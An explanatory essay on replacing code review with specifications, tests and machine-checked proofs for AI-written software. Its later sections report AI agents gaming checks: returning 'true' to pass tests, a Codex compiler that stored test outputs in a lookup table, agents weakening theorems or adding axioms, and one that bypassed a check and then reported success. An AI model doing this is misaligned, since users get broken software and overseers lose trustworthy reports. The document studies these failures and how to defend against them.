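# Reading Specifications Instead of Implementations in AI-Built Systems

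## What is a specification, and what does it leave open?

AI systems now write code, mathematical proofs and hardware designs faster than people can read them. One proposal is that people read only a statement of what each component must do and let a machine check that the component does it. The proposal draws on ideas that programmers developed decades before language models existed, when they didn't have time to read each other's code.

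A *specification* states what a component must do and leaves open how. The *implementation* is what does the work, such as program code, a circuit, the text of a proof, or a trained model. An *interface* is the part of a component that its users may rely on, meaning its operations, their inputs and outputs, and whatever its maker promises about them.

Programmers depend on this division every day. The programming language Java includes BigInteger, a component for arithmetic on very large whole numbers. Teachers at MIT point out that someone with only its code would have to start by reading the constructor and three other routines, including one named trustedStripLeadingZeroInts. Lecturers at the University of Washington (2017) add that code does not show which details of its behaviour are essential and which are incidental. If a routine returns names in alphabetical order, for example, someone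 reading the code cannot tell whether next year's version will do the same.

### One request, two readings

"Remove the duplicates from a list" can be read in two ways. Given [1,2,3,2,4], one programmer will return [1,2,3,4], keeping one copy of each number. Another will return [1,3,4], removing 2 entirely because it appeared twice. The example comes from HumanEval, a well-known set of Python exercises, and the exercise calls for [1,3,4]. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) used it in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* to show how ambiguous an ordinary sentence can be. According to Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, a language model typically answers the request with a program that returns [1,2,3,4].

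Call these the keep-one reading and the drop-all reading. A programmer can pin down either of them with a condition on the result. In Python, `assert` stops the program if the condition after it is false, and `set()` strips a list of its repeats and its order. For keep-one:

```python
assert set(result) == set(numbers)
assert len(result) == len(set(result))
```

In words: the result contains exactly the values that the input contains, and it contains no value twice. For drop-all:

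```python
assert set(result) == {x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1}
assert len(result) == len(set(result))
```

Under drop-all, the result contains exactly the values that occur once in the input, with no duplicates. No program can satisfy both specifications on every list, because for [1,1] keep-one requires [1] and drop-all requires the empty list. The two agree on lists without repeats, so a user who tests the program only on lists like [5,6,7] won't find the ambiguity.

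Conditions like these are easy to get slightly wrong. Endres and colleagues had GPT-4 write one for each reading. Its keep-one condition required only that the input and output have the same number of distinct values, so it accepts the original list unchanged, and even [6,7,8,9]. Its drop-all condition required every number in the output to occur exactly once in the input, which the empty list satisfies. Lahiri's later version of drop-all also requires every number that occurs once in the input to appear in the output, but it still accepts [1,1,3,4].

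### Preconditions, postconditions and contracts

The practice of describing a program by what is true before and after it runs owes most to Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which built on work by Robert Floyd. Textbooks now write his central notation as {P} C {Q}, as a University of Washington course (2021) does, though Hoare put the braces around the program. The notation means that if P is true when the program C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. P is the *precondition* and Q is the *postcondition*. In the duplicates example, P is "true", since any list of numbers will do, and Q is one of the two pairs of assertions above.

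Because of the words "and C finishes", a program can satisfy its specification without ever finishing. Hoare's own worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. To divide 17 by 5, the program subtracts 5 three times, which gives a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 2. Hoare proved that when the program ends, x equals the remainder plus y times the quotient, and the remainder is smaller than y. His precondition was "true", which allows y to be 0. If it is, the program subtracts 0 forever, and the proved statement still holds because it only covers runs that finish. Hoare acknowledged that his rules gave no basis for proving that a program ends. He also concluded that a programmer may always replace one subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness, and the whole idea of leaving code unread depends on this.

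Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, turned the precondition and postcondition into a way of dividing responsibility. His example was a Paris courier. The customer must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours, but owes nothing if the package is too heavy or the customer has not paid. A software *contract* likewise states what the caller must ensure and what the component then guarantees. A false precondition is a bug in the caller, and a false postcondition is a bug in the component. Meyer treated a missing postcondition as the condition "true", which any outcome satisfies. This is the extreme case of a *vacuous specification*, one so weak that useless implementations satisfy it.

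Neither Hoare nor Meyer settles where one component should stop and the next begin. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, addressed this question with a small indexing program, which rotates each line of a text word by word and lists all the rotations alphabetically. He compared two designs. The first had a module for each processing step. In the second, each module hid a single design decision from the rest, and its interface revealed as little as possible about its workings. Changing how the program stored its lines would have required changes to every module in the first design but only one in the second. Parnas also judged that a reader could understand the first design only as a whole, though he called this judgement subjective.

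Parnas then found what he called a design error in his own better version. Its interface fixed the order in which the rotations came out, though the other modules needed only each rotation to appear exactly once, with its original line identified. Fixing the order ruled out some good implementations, such as one that produced the rotations already sorted.

### A specification as a set of programs

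MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2026) has students imagine a space in which every point is a program. A specification is a region of that space containing all the programs that satisfy it. One specification is *stronger* than another if its region is a smaller part of the other's. Parnas's mistake was to fix the order, which shrank the region without helping anyone.

In *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, Wayne also treats a specification as the set of programs it allows. He uses the usual technical term, saying that a specification that narrows this set *refines* the original. In his example, a client asks for a tool that converts miles to kilometres. "A textbox on a website" refines the request but leaves open whether the conversion factor is 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. Wayne says refinement can stop once the client would be content with any reasonable program left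 in the set. As long as the set contains more than one program, the specification is different from code, though engineers dispute how much the two differ in practice.

For [1,2,3,2,4], the keep-one postcondition permits 24 different results, one for each order of the four numbers. If the specification also requires the values in order of first appearance, it permits only [1,2,3,4]. Fewer programs satisfy this stricter specification, but they still include every method of producing that list, fast or slow.

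Strengthening a precondition, by contrast, weakens the specification, because more programs satisfy it. If the caller must supply a sorted list, a program that only compares each number with its neighbour qualifies. Without that precondition, the program fails on [1,2,3,2,4], because the two 2s are not adjacent. According to the MIT text, a new specification is at least as strong as the old one if its precondition is no stronger and, for all inputs the old one covered, its postcondition is no weaker. An engineer can then replace the old specification with the new one without breaking any existing caller.

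Some systems, such as a web server or a bank's ledger, keep running and responding without ever returning a final answer, so a specification can't be a condition on their result. *Formal specs as sets of behaviors* (2025) treats a specification as a test of whether a given sequence of events is correct, which defines a set of correct sequences. If someone sets up a new counter, increments it once and reads 4, that sequence is outside the set. A program satisfies the specification when every sequence it can produce is in the set.

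### From a sentence to a reference program

Specifications differ in how much they pin down and in what it takes to check them. Each one below is an attempt to state the keep-one reading.

| Form | For the duplicates example | A program that passes and should not |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | "Remove the duplicates from a list" | One that follows the drop-all reading |
| Example test | [1,2,3,2,4] must give [1,2,3,4] | One that returns [1,2,3,4] for every input |
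| Type | Takes a list of integers, returns a list of integers | One that returns its input unchanged |
| Contract checked at run time | The two keep-one assertions, evaluated at each call | One that fails on a list nobody has supplied yet |
| Logical contract | The same condition, with a proof for every list | One that takes a week to answer |
| Reference program | A simple program whose output the real one must match on every list | One that matches it and exhausts the computer's memory |

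The order runs only roughly from weak to strong. A program that returns the distinct values in reverse satisfies the logical contract but fails the example test, so neither is stronger than the other in MIT's sense.

Everything in the table except the prose is a *formal specification*. It is written in a language with an exact meaning, so a machine can check an implementation against it. Most programmers already write one kind, example tests. Property-based tests extend these by having the programmer state a general property, which a tool then checks on thousands of random inputs. *The Specification Spectrum* (Livshits) illustrates this with a sorting function, whose property is that no number in the output exceeds the one after it. A function that always returns the empty list also satisfies that property.

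A *type* is a label on data or on a function. The compiler checks it, which rules out some misuse before the program runs. Types are weak specifications in most languages, but some languages allow much stronger ones. Livshits's example is a matrix multiplication whose type requires the number of columns in one matrix to match the number of rows in the other, so a program with mismatched dimensions does not compile. Logical contracts are stronger still and need a proof. Dafny and Verus are languages built for writing such contracts. Lahiri places small special-purpose languages beyond logical contracts, where the specification is complete enough for a tool to generate correct code from it.

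A reference program is a shortcut to a strong specification. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, proposes that a person and an AI write a slow but obviously correct program together, after which the AI writes a fast one and proves the two equivalent. For keep-one, the slow program could be this:

```python
def reference(numbers):
    result = []
    for x in numbers:
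        if x not in result:
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

The slow version goes through the list and copies each number unless it has copied that number before. The fast version, which is the model's answer in Lahiri's example, is the single line `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`. To check this line, a reader has to know how Python's dictionaries treat repeated keys and in what order they keep them, which the slow version doesn't require. But the slow version has the drawback that Parnas ran into. It returns values in order of first appearance, so an implementation that must match it exactly has to do the same, whether or not anybody wanted that order. The MIT text warns against specifications that spell out steps for much the same reason: users may come to rely on details that the author never meant to promise.

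### What the duplicates example leaves open

Neither pair of assertions specifies order, and real libraries differ on it. The description of a Python function by Tim Peters, hosted by ActiveState, guarantees only "some permutation" of the distinct items. The Haskell function nubOrd, in Hackage's *Data.Containers.ListUtils*, keeps the first occurrence of each. Both correctly implement keep-one, but a program that needs the original order will work with nubOrd and may break with the Python function.

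The specification also leaves speed open. Peters wrote his function to try a quick method first and fall back on slower ones. If the items can't be put in a lookup table or sorted, the time grows with the square of the list's length. In *how to remove multiple occurrences of a string within a list?* (D'Aprano, 2007), a user of a Python mailing list wonders why a correct one-line program for drop-all takes so long. D'Aprano answered that it walks through the entire list again for every item. A million items require a trillion comparisons, while a program that first tallied the items in a table would need two passes. The table takes up memory, though, and the assertions don't limit that either. An author who cares about speed or memory can write a limit into the specification. Carnegie Mellon's *Designing Interface Specifications* (2025) includes such quality attributes in its definition of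 a specification, alongside behaviour.

The assertions also have a less obvious gap, because they compare the result with `numbers` only after the function has run. A function that empties the caller's list and returns an empty list passes both pairs, since both lists are then empty. Meyer's language, Eiffel, has a keyword, `old`, that refers to a value as it was when the call began, and a careful author would use its equivalent here. Even then, the specification would permit a function that also wrote every list it received to a file. These are examples of *unspecified behaviour*, which is anything a component does that its specification neither requires nor forbids. Much of it is left open deliberately so that the implementer is free to find a better method. Wayne excludes the harmful cases by assuming good faith, and his example of bad faith is a miles-to-kilometres converter that also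 mines cryptocurrency.

A specification can replace the code as the thing people read only if it is *legible*, meaning that a competent person can read it, in the time available, well enough to judge it. Judging it means deciding whether every program it allows would be acceptable, which takes more than following the notation. Endres and colleagues offered GPT-4's drop-all condition, one short line, as something a programmer could check against their own intent, but a reader could follow every symbol and still not think of the empty list. Length matters too, because a ten-thousand-line specification may be clear on every page and still not be legible to a reviewer who has one afternoon.

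## Why would people stop reading implementations?

People would stop reading implementations mainly because there is too much code to read. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's shared codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, a typical engineer there added eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the number of lines doesn't measure their quality. But reviewers have to read the lines whatever their quality. A team that spent an hour a day on review in 2024 would need eight hours a day to read eight times as much code with the same care.

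Other companies are moving the same way at different speeds. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Developers' estimates averaged about 30% across more than 500 organisations in the first quarter of 2026, according to *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* by the measurement company DX.

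Programmers usually submit their changes as *pull requests*, batches that a colleague reviews before they join the shared code. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as saying he shipped 27 AI-written pull requests in one day. A colleague reviewing them over eight hours would have had under 18 minutes for each. The median pull request also grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026, according to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*. Trellis (2026) examined its own use of AI and found that its team merged 55% more pull requests a month while human review comments rose only 19%, which works out to nearly a quarter fewer comments per pull request.

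Anthropic's experience suggests that human reviewers left few comments because they missed problems, not because the code was clean. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced AI reviewers, and that engineers marked less than 1% of the AI's findings as wrong. In a talk described by O'Reilly, Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code, explained that the human reviewer now skims most pull requests for design problems and assumes that the code works. However, Anthropic estimated that AI review would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

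### The proposal

In *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann says that careful review by hand uses up most of the time that AI saves. He thinks people can stop reading the code altogether if AI proves it correct, and he expects programmers to ignore proved code as they already ignore the machine code that a compiler generates.

Kleppmann's argument is mainly about cost. The best-known proved program is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of code, and proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of code. For most software, living with the bugs is cheaper than that. Kleppmann expects AI to bring the cost down, and he thinks proofs suit language models unusually well because a small program called a *proof checker* rejects any invalid proof and the model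 can try again. He doesn't expect bugs to disappear, and people will still have to check whether the AI proved the properties they cared about.

Kleppmann expected full automation within a few years. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura reports that by February 2026 a general-purpose model had, with little human guidance, rewritten the zlib compression library in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file recovers the original. De Moura created Lean, a language in which people write programs together with proofs about them. He predicts that specification will become "the core engineering discipline", and he believes it was always the real work. Unlike Kleppmann, he requires the tool that checks the code to be independent of the AI that writes it, because a vendor selling both has a conflict of interest. He also points out that a specification for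 a voting system or a medical device contains value judgements, which people can examine more easily in a public specification than in code.

The physicist Max Tegmark calls this approach "vericoding" in *Provably Safe AI*. A person writes the formal specification, an AI writes the program and the proof, and the person needs only a small proof checker.

Scidonia, a company that makes a verification tool for Python, states the case most bluntly. Its *Code Will Become Opaque* argues that programmers need to understand only the contracts at the interface, and that the code behind them can be as opaque as machine code. Its example is a function that transfers money between two accounts. The caller must ensure that the amount is not negative and that the sender has at least that much. The function then guarantees that the sender's balance is not negative and that the total of the two balances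 is unchanged.

### What has to be true

Suppose Ann has 50, Ben has 20, and Ann sends Ben 30. A function that moves no money at all satisfies Scidonia's contract, because Ann's balance is still above zero and the total is still 70. So does a function that takes 30 from Ben and gives it to Ann, leaving Ben with −10. A theorem prover would accept both, and it would be right to, since the contract permits both. To leave code unread without this kind of surprise, people need four premises to hold:

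1. The specification says everything that matters.
2. A person can read the specification and judge it.
3. Someone can check that the implementation conforms without trusting its maker.
4. Whatever the specification omits is harmless or contained.

The case for the proposal stands or falls with these.

Scidonia's contract is incomplete, even though the function has only four lines. This gap is easy to fix by requiring Ann's balance to fall by 30 and Ben's to rise by 30, but in a large system nobody may know the full list of requirements. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Thariq Shihipar said that a codebase is itself a specification and may be the only copy, because no one knows every branch of it. Requirements other than correct output are particularly easy to leave out. According to *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), the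 report of a workshop of software researchers, AI-written code often does its basic job but falls short on speed, security or numerical accuracy. De Moura imagines an AI rewriting an encryption library so that its running time varies slightly with the secret key, which lets an attacker work out the key. The new library passes every test, and a proof exposes the leak only because the specification in his example requires constant running time.

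Judging a specification is a separate problem from writing a complete one. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow Scidonia's contract, but many would not notice that it never requires any money to move. Scidonia has the AI write the contracts and asks the programmer only to agree that they describe what is wanted, so that agreement is the only safeguard against such a gap. Congdon (2025), in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, supports the proposal but doubts that most engineers are ready for this job. He thinks reviewing an AI-written formal specification is useless unless the reviewer knows the proof system well enough to find holes in the specification. Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write proofs like seL4's. Reading a specification is much easier, but he agrees that it still takes expertise.

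Proof supports the third premise best, because a proof checker gives the same result whoever wrote the proof. Tests support it less well if the AI that wrote the code can also see or edit them. AI reviewers are somewhere in between. Claude may catch many mistakes when reviewing Claude's code, but it may also share the blind spots that produced them.

The fourth premise, containment, is a backstop in case a specification omits something that matters, because engineers can rarely be sure that they have thought of everything. Containment means limiting what a component can do, regardless of its code. For example, a duplicate-removing function that secretly saves its users' lists can't send them anywhere if it runs without network access.

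### Three versions of not reading

People who say they no longer read code mean quite different things by it, and they rely on the four premises to different degrees.

In the mildest case, people leave code unread but can still read it when they need to. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely about AI tools, no longer reviews every line that AI writes for him, even in software that other people depend on. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) compares this to using another team's image-resizing service. He would read the documentation, try the service on some images, and open its code only if something went wrong. The comparison makes him uneasy because Claude, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. He also worries that each success will make him more likely to trust the model at the wrong moment.

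The Claude Code team has divided its code by how much damage a mistake could do. Named owners still read every change to the core of the product, while AI alone reviews a growing share of changes to the outer layers. The team took more than six months to reach this point. People reviewed everything at first, and stopped only for files where the AI reviewer was catching every problem. When a change later caused an incident, the team added it to the cases it uses to test new versions of the reviewer.

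Charlie Kindel, an engineer who led software teams at Microsoft and Amazon, goes further. In *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (Kindel, 2026), he says he built or upgraded five significant products in 120 days without seeing their code. He studies the specification most closely, then the automated checks, then the running product. He opens the code only when a check fails strangely or something looks expensive or insecure. His main condition is that someone has carefully examined what each check measures. Kindel reports that Robert Martin, who wrote a well-known book on clean code, has taken a similar position and puts his AI agents under what Martin calls extreme constraints.

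All of them assume, perhaps optimistically, that the code will make sense if they ever need to open it. Three Dots Labs argues that 50,000 lines of AI-written code are much harder to review than the same amount written by a person, and that programmers should keep code readable because they remain accountable for it.

Kleppmann's version is code that may be unreadable but comes with a proof. Nobody plans to read the code, even after a failure, so the AI can make it very fast and very strange. Whether the code can be trusted then depends on the specification and the *trusted base*, which is everything else that must be right for the proof's guarantee to hold, such as the proof checker and the hardware.

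The riskiest approach is to only test the code and never read it. StrongDM, a security software company, set up a three-person team in July 2025 with the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that when the team added tests, the AI agents found shortcuts, such as a function that just returned "true". The team therefore wrote *scenarios*, start-to-finish descriptions of what a user is trying to do, and often stored them outside the codebase. It also built imitations of Slack, Google Docs and other services so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. An AI judges what fraction of the runs would probably satisfy the user.

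Hidden scenarios are harder to cheat on than visible tests, but they only cover situations that someone thought to include, and another model judges the results. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) was struck that the team used this approach for software that manages user permissions, the last place he would expect unreviewed AI code. He was also put off by McCarthy's benchmark of at least $1,000 of AI use per engineer per day, which he calculates as $20,000 a month. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) warns that the approach inverts the usual way of assigning responsibility for what software does, and that regulation isn't ready for it.

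Aaron Stannard is more cautious about when testing is enough, though he has also shipped a program whose code he rarely reads. In *Software 2.0*, he describes this program, a parser that breaks typed computer commands into their parts. His AI assistant uses it to recognise commands that the user has already approved, so a mistake could let through one the user never allowed. He says such code can go unread when the task is narrow, checking takes little effort and feedback is fast. The parser only reports how a command is built, and it stops with a warning if the command is too complicated. It can process thousands of test commands in under a minute, and any failure in real use becomes a new test. Stannard thinks most projects don't meet these conditions, and he still advises people to read most AI-written code. He singles out applications that handle personal data and secrets as ones that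 take a lot of effort to check.

### How far the compiler comparison goes

Kleppmann, Kindel and Scidonia all compare unread AI code to the output of a compiler. Programmers once wrote machine instructions by hand, and now almost nobody looks at them. O'Reilly makes the same comparison in an essay on specification-driven development and concludes that specification and testing can probably replace code review.

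But programmers have good reasons to trust an established compiler. Millions of people use the same compiler, so someone is likely to run into a serious bug and report it. Its input is in a programming language with a largely exact meaning, so people can tell when the output is wrong. AI-written code is new each time, and its first users may be the first people to run it. The input is often ordinary prose, which Burns and colleagues call a lossy way to convey what someone wants. The AI may therefore have to choose between readings such as keep-one and drop-all, which a compiler never has to do.

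A reader who replied to Kindel also pointed out that a compiler's output is reproducible, unlike an AI's. A team can partly get around this by keeping and testing the code the AI wrote. Kindel instead deletes everything except the specification and the tests and has the AI write the program again, so anything the specification left open, such as the order of a list, may come out differently.

A program does not earn this trust just by being a compiler, either. Anthropic used AI agents to write a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. It can build a working version of Linux, but De Moura objects that it contains values hard-coded to pass its tests and expects it to fail on other programs.

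The comparison works better for proved code, because the proof checker can do the compiler's job. Many people use the same checker, and its input has an exact meaning, so the AI's unpredictability matters much less. But source code normally determines what the program will do, and the compiler has to preserve that behavior. Given Scidonia's four-line function, a correct compiler must produce instructions that move 30 from Ann to Ben, whereas an AI given only the contract can leave the money where it is and still prove its program correct.

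## How can someone who has not read the code know that it meets its specification?

Types, tests, run-time contracts and proofs all let someone check code without reading it. They differ in how many inputs they cover and in what the person still has to trust. A small bug in the duplicates function makes the differences visible. The slow version of that function copies each number unless it has copied it before. Suppose an AI tries to speed it up by comparing each number with only the last three numbers it copied:

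```python
def dedupe(numbers):
    result = []
    for x in numbers:
        if x not in result[-3:]:
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

In Python, `result[-3:]` means the last three items of `result`, or all of them if there are fewer. The function turns [1,2,3,2,4] into [1,2,3,4], as it should. But given [1,2,3,4,1], it compares the final 1 only with 2, 3 and 4, so it returns a list still containing 1 twice.

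### Types, tests and contracts

A type checker accepts this function, which establishes only that every list of integers produces another list of integers. Anyone who relies on this guarantee has to trust only the type checker.

Types in some languages can express much more. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a blog post by the programmer Adam Langley, shows a Lean function that reads n bytes from a file and whose type guarantees that the result is exactly n bytes long. A Lean type could even include the whole keep-one condition. But Lean would then accept the function only if it came with a proof, so the type would no longer be an easy check.

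Example tests show that the function gave the right answer on the inputs someone tried. Anyone who relies on them assumes that it also gives the right answer on other inputs. A tester can avoid this assumption for very small inputs by trying them all. For example, there are only 121 lists of up to four items that use just the values 1, 2 and 3 (one empty list, 3 lists of one item, 9 of two, 27 of three and 81 of four), and a computer can test them all in well under a second.

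The faulty function passes all 121 tests. It would pass on every list of up to four items, whatever the values, because it has copied at most three numbers by the time it reaches the fourth. The shortest list that exposes the bug has five items. A tester could try lists of five, but a slightly different bug might appear only in lists of six or sixty, and no finite number of tests covers every length.

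A tool can cover more cases by checking the two keep-one assertions on thousands of randomly generated lists. Whether it finds the bug depends on how it generates them. If it fills five-item lists with digits from 0 to 9, about one list in twenty exposes the bug, so a thousand tests would almost certainly find it. If it picks from the four billion values of a 32-bit integer, only about one list in four billion does, because numbers almost never repeat. The tester therefore has to trust the generator as well as the assertions.

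A run-time contract checks the same two assertions every time the program calls the function in real use. When someone supplies [1,2,3,4,1], the result has five items but only four distinct values, so the second assertion fails and the program stops. No result that violates the contract reaches the rest of the program, even on an input nobody thought of, whoever wrote the function.

When a runtime check fails, it stops the program, but stopping in the middle of a payment, or inside a medical device, may do as much harm as giving a wrong answer. The checks also protect nobody if they are turned off, and Python skips every `assert` when run with the `-O` option.

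### Proving the duplicates function

A proof covers every list before anyone runs the program. The one below is for the slow version, which compares x with everything in `result`. It relies on a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before a loop starts and stays true each time the loop goes round. Here the invariant has two parts:

- `result` contains exactly the values in the part of the list that the function has processed so far.
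- `result` contains no value twice.

Before the loop starts, the function has processed nothing and `result` is empty, so both parts are true.

Now suppose that both parts of the invariant are true when the function reaches some number x. If x is already in `result`, the function does not change `result`. The processed part of the list now includes x, but `result` already contained that value, so the invariant still holds. If x is not in `result`, the function adds it. The processed part and `result` then both gain the value x, and `result` contains it only once, so the invariant still holds.

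When the loop ends, the function has processed the whole list. The invariant is then equivalent to the keep-one specification, which says that `result` contains every value in the list exactly once and no other values. The loop must end because it goes through a finite list one item at a time and never makes that list longer. This argument holds for finite lists of any length, whatever values they contain.

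The same proof fails for the faulty version, at the step that reveals the bug. That version adds x whenever x is not among the last three items of `result`, but the proof needs x to be absent from all of `result`, which doesn't follow from that check. For example, if `result` is [1,2,3,4] and x is 1, the code adds x even though `result` already contains it.

In Dafny, a programmer or an AI writes the invariant next to the loop, and an automatic solver tries to confirm each step. In Lean, the author usually has to supply more of the steps. Either way, the person relying on the proof has to trust the specification and the trusted base, where faults sometimes turn up, but doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the code or the proof.

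### When the AI can see the tests

Tests have another weakness when an AI writes the code. The AI can keep revising a program until the tests pass, whether or not the program does what its user wanted.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how large this problem is. It sets 30 programming tasks, from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each task comes with an English description and a set of tests that the AI can run any number of times. These visible tests try one feature at a time.

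A second set of tests, which the AI never sees, combines the same features. In the database task, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test may require all three in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, so a program that meets the description should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues define the gap as

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

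One database passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points.

Every model tested could pass nearly all the visible tests on every task, but Claude Code's average score was 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests, depending on the procedure that chose which version of a program to keep improving.

The gap also grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code (28 in the paper's abstract). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

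The most blatant case came from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which had to write a compiler for the language C. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its compiler looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

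Deliberate cheating like this was rare. Far more often, the AI wrote features that worked separately but not together. In the database with the 65-point gap, the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues call every positive gap *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure. That term seems too strong for an unintentional failure, since combining features is harder than building them one by one. Either way, someone who saw only the visible score would overestimate the program.

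Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest still had one. Newer models have since overtaken those used in the experiments, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, so the gap may well be smaller today.

Better visible tests helped only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues let the AI see tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. That task has only 11 hidden tests, so the drop amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler task, which has 299 hidden tests, the gap grew by 25 points. More rounds of revision didn't reliably help either. In the team's earlier experiments on making code faster, the gap between apparent and real success grew from 26 points after 10 rounds to 58 after 100.

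Zhao and colleagues also ran their tests on the C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents, which De Moura had expected to fail on programs outside its own test suite. It did better than he expected, passing 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, although about half of the hidden tests came from the suite its developers had used. It also handled more than 97% of the valid programs that combined features. Almost all its failures were on invalid programs, which a C compiler should reject. For example, it accepted a program that passed three numbers to a function that takes two. The developers' suite contained only valid programs, so the compiler had never been tested on rejecting invalid ones.

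### Why the proof can go unread

Even hidden tests like StrongDM's are only a sample of what users might do. A proof checker offers a stronger kind of protection.

A formal proof is a series of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. Finding the steps can take great ingenuity, but checking one only means comparing it with the rules, so the checker can be a small program. A language model can guess at steps without doing harm, because a wrong guess only produces an error message, which the model uses to try again.

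This loop needs little supervision. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) is a researcher's account of using Claude to prove part of a compiler correct. The researcher describes leaving the model alone for many hours and coming back to find whole sections of the proof finished.

Langley's post explains that nobody needs to read the result, because once the statement of a theorem is right, it matters only that a proof exists. The statement serves as the specification and the proof as the implementation. Lean builds this division into the language. According to *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), one theorem can use another theorem's statement but not the details of its proof.

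ImperialViolet gives two practical reasons to care about a proof's contents. A badly organised proof is harder to repair when the code changes, and a complicated one can use enormous amounts of memory during checking, though neither problem makes a false statement pass.

People can verify a large project without carefully reviewing most of its specifications. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how AI agents helped verify xv6, a small operating system, and wrote a specification for every function in its kernel. These specifications are only steps towards one final theorem about the whole system, and if two of them conflict, the proof of that theorem fails. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could therefore audit them less strictly, as long as the final theorem was the one they wanted.

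An AI can still get an undeserved pass by changing what the checker checks. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a missing proof. Dafny and Verus programs can assume a false statement, from which anything can be proved. An AI might also replace a difficult postcondition with "true". Bursuc and colleagues wrote a script that looks for such tricks, and they advise preventing the AI from editing the specification.

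These dangers are real. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes weaken a theorem without reporting it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), about security software that AI agents wrote and proved, describes an agent that bypassed a weak check and then reported success. One of Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents changed the xv6 code and added an axiom, an assumption that the checker accepts without proof, which hid a bug the agent had not noticed. Other agents rewrote function specifications to make them easier to prove.

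Kaashoek and Zeldovich responded by keeping specifications and proofs in separate files, so the agents knew which files to leave alone. Their system also lists every axiom the final theorem depends on. Checks like these take far less work than reading the proof, because a program can easily find a changed specification or an extra axiom.

Someone also has to run the checker. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about mathematics in Lean, describes how Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at 13 million lines of Lean that prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The author isolated the files from the rest of the computer, because code from an AI could in principle delete things while Lean was checking it. The computer then ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and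 500 gigabytes of memory, where the check succeeded.

A successful check also means little to someone who hasn't read the theorem's statement. About 290 of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

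### What a proof costs

The seL4 kernel shows how much work proof used to take. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the kernel took only about two person-years to build but twenty to prove. Kleppmann calculates that this was half a day of proof work for each line of C.

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues tested nine language models on formal specifications written in three languages. For each specification, a model had to write a program and a proof that the program met the specification. The model usually had five attempts and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

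| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

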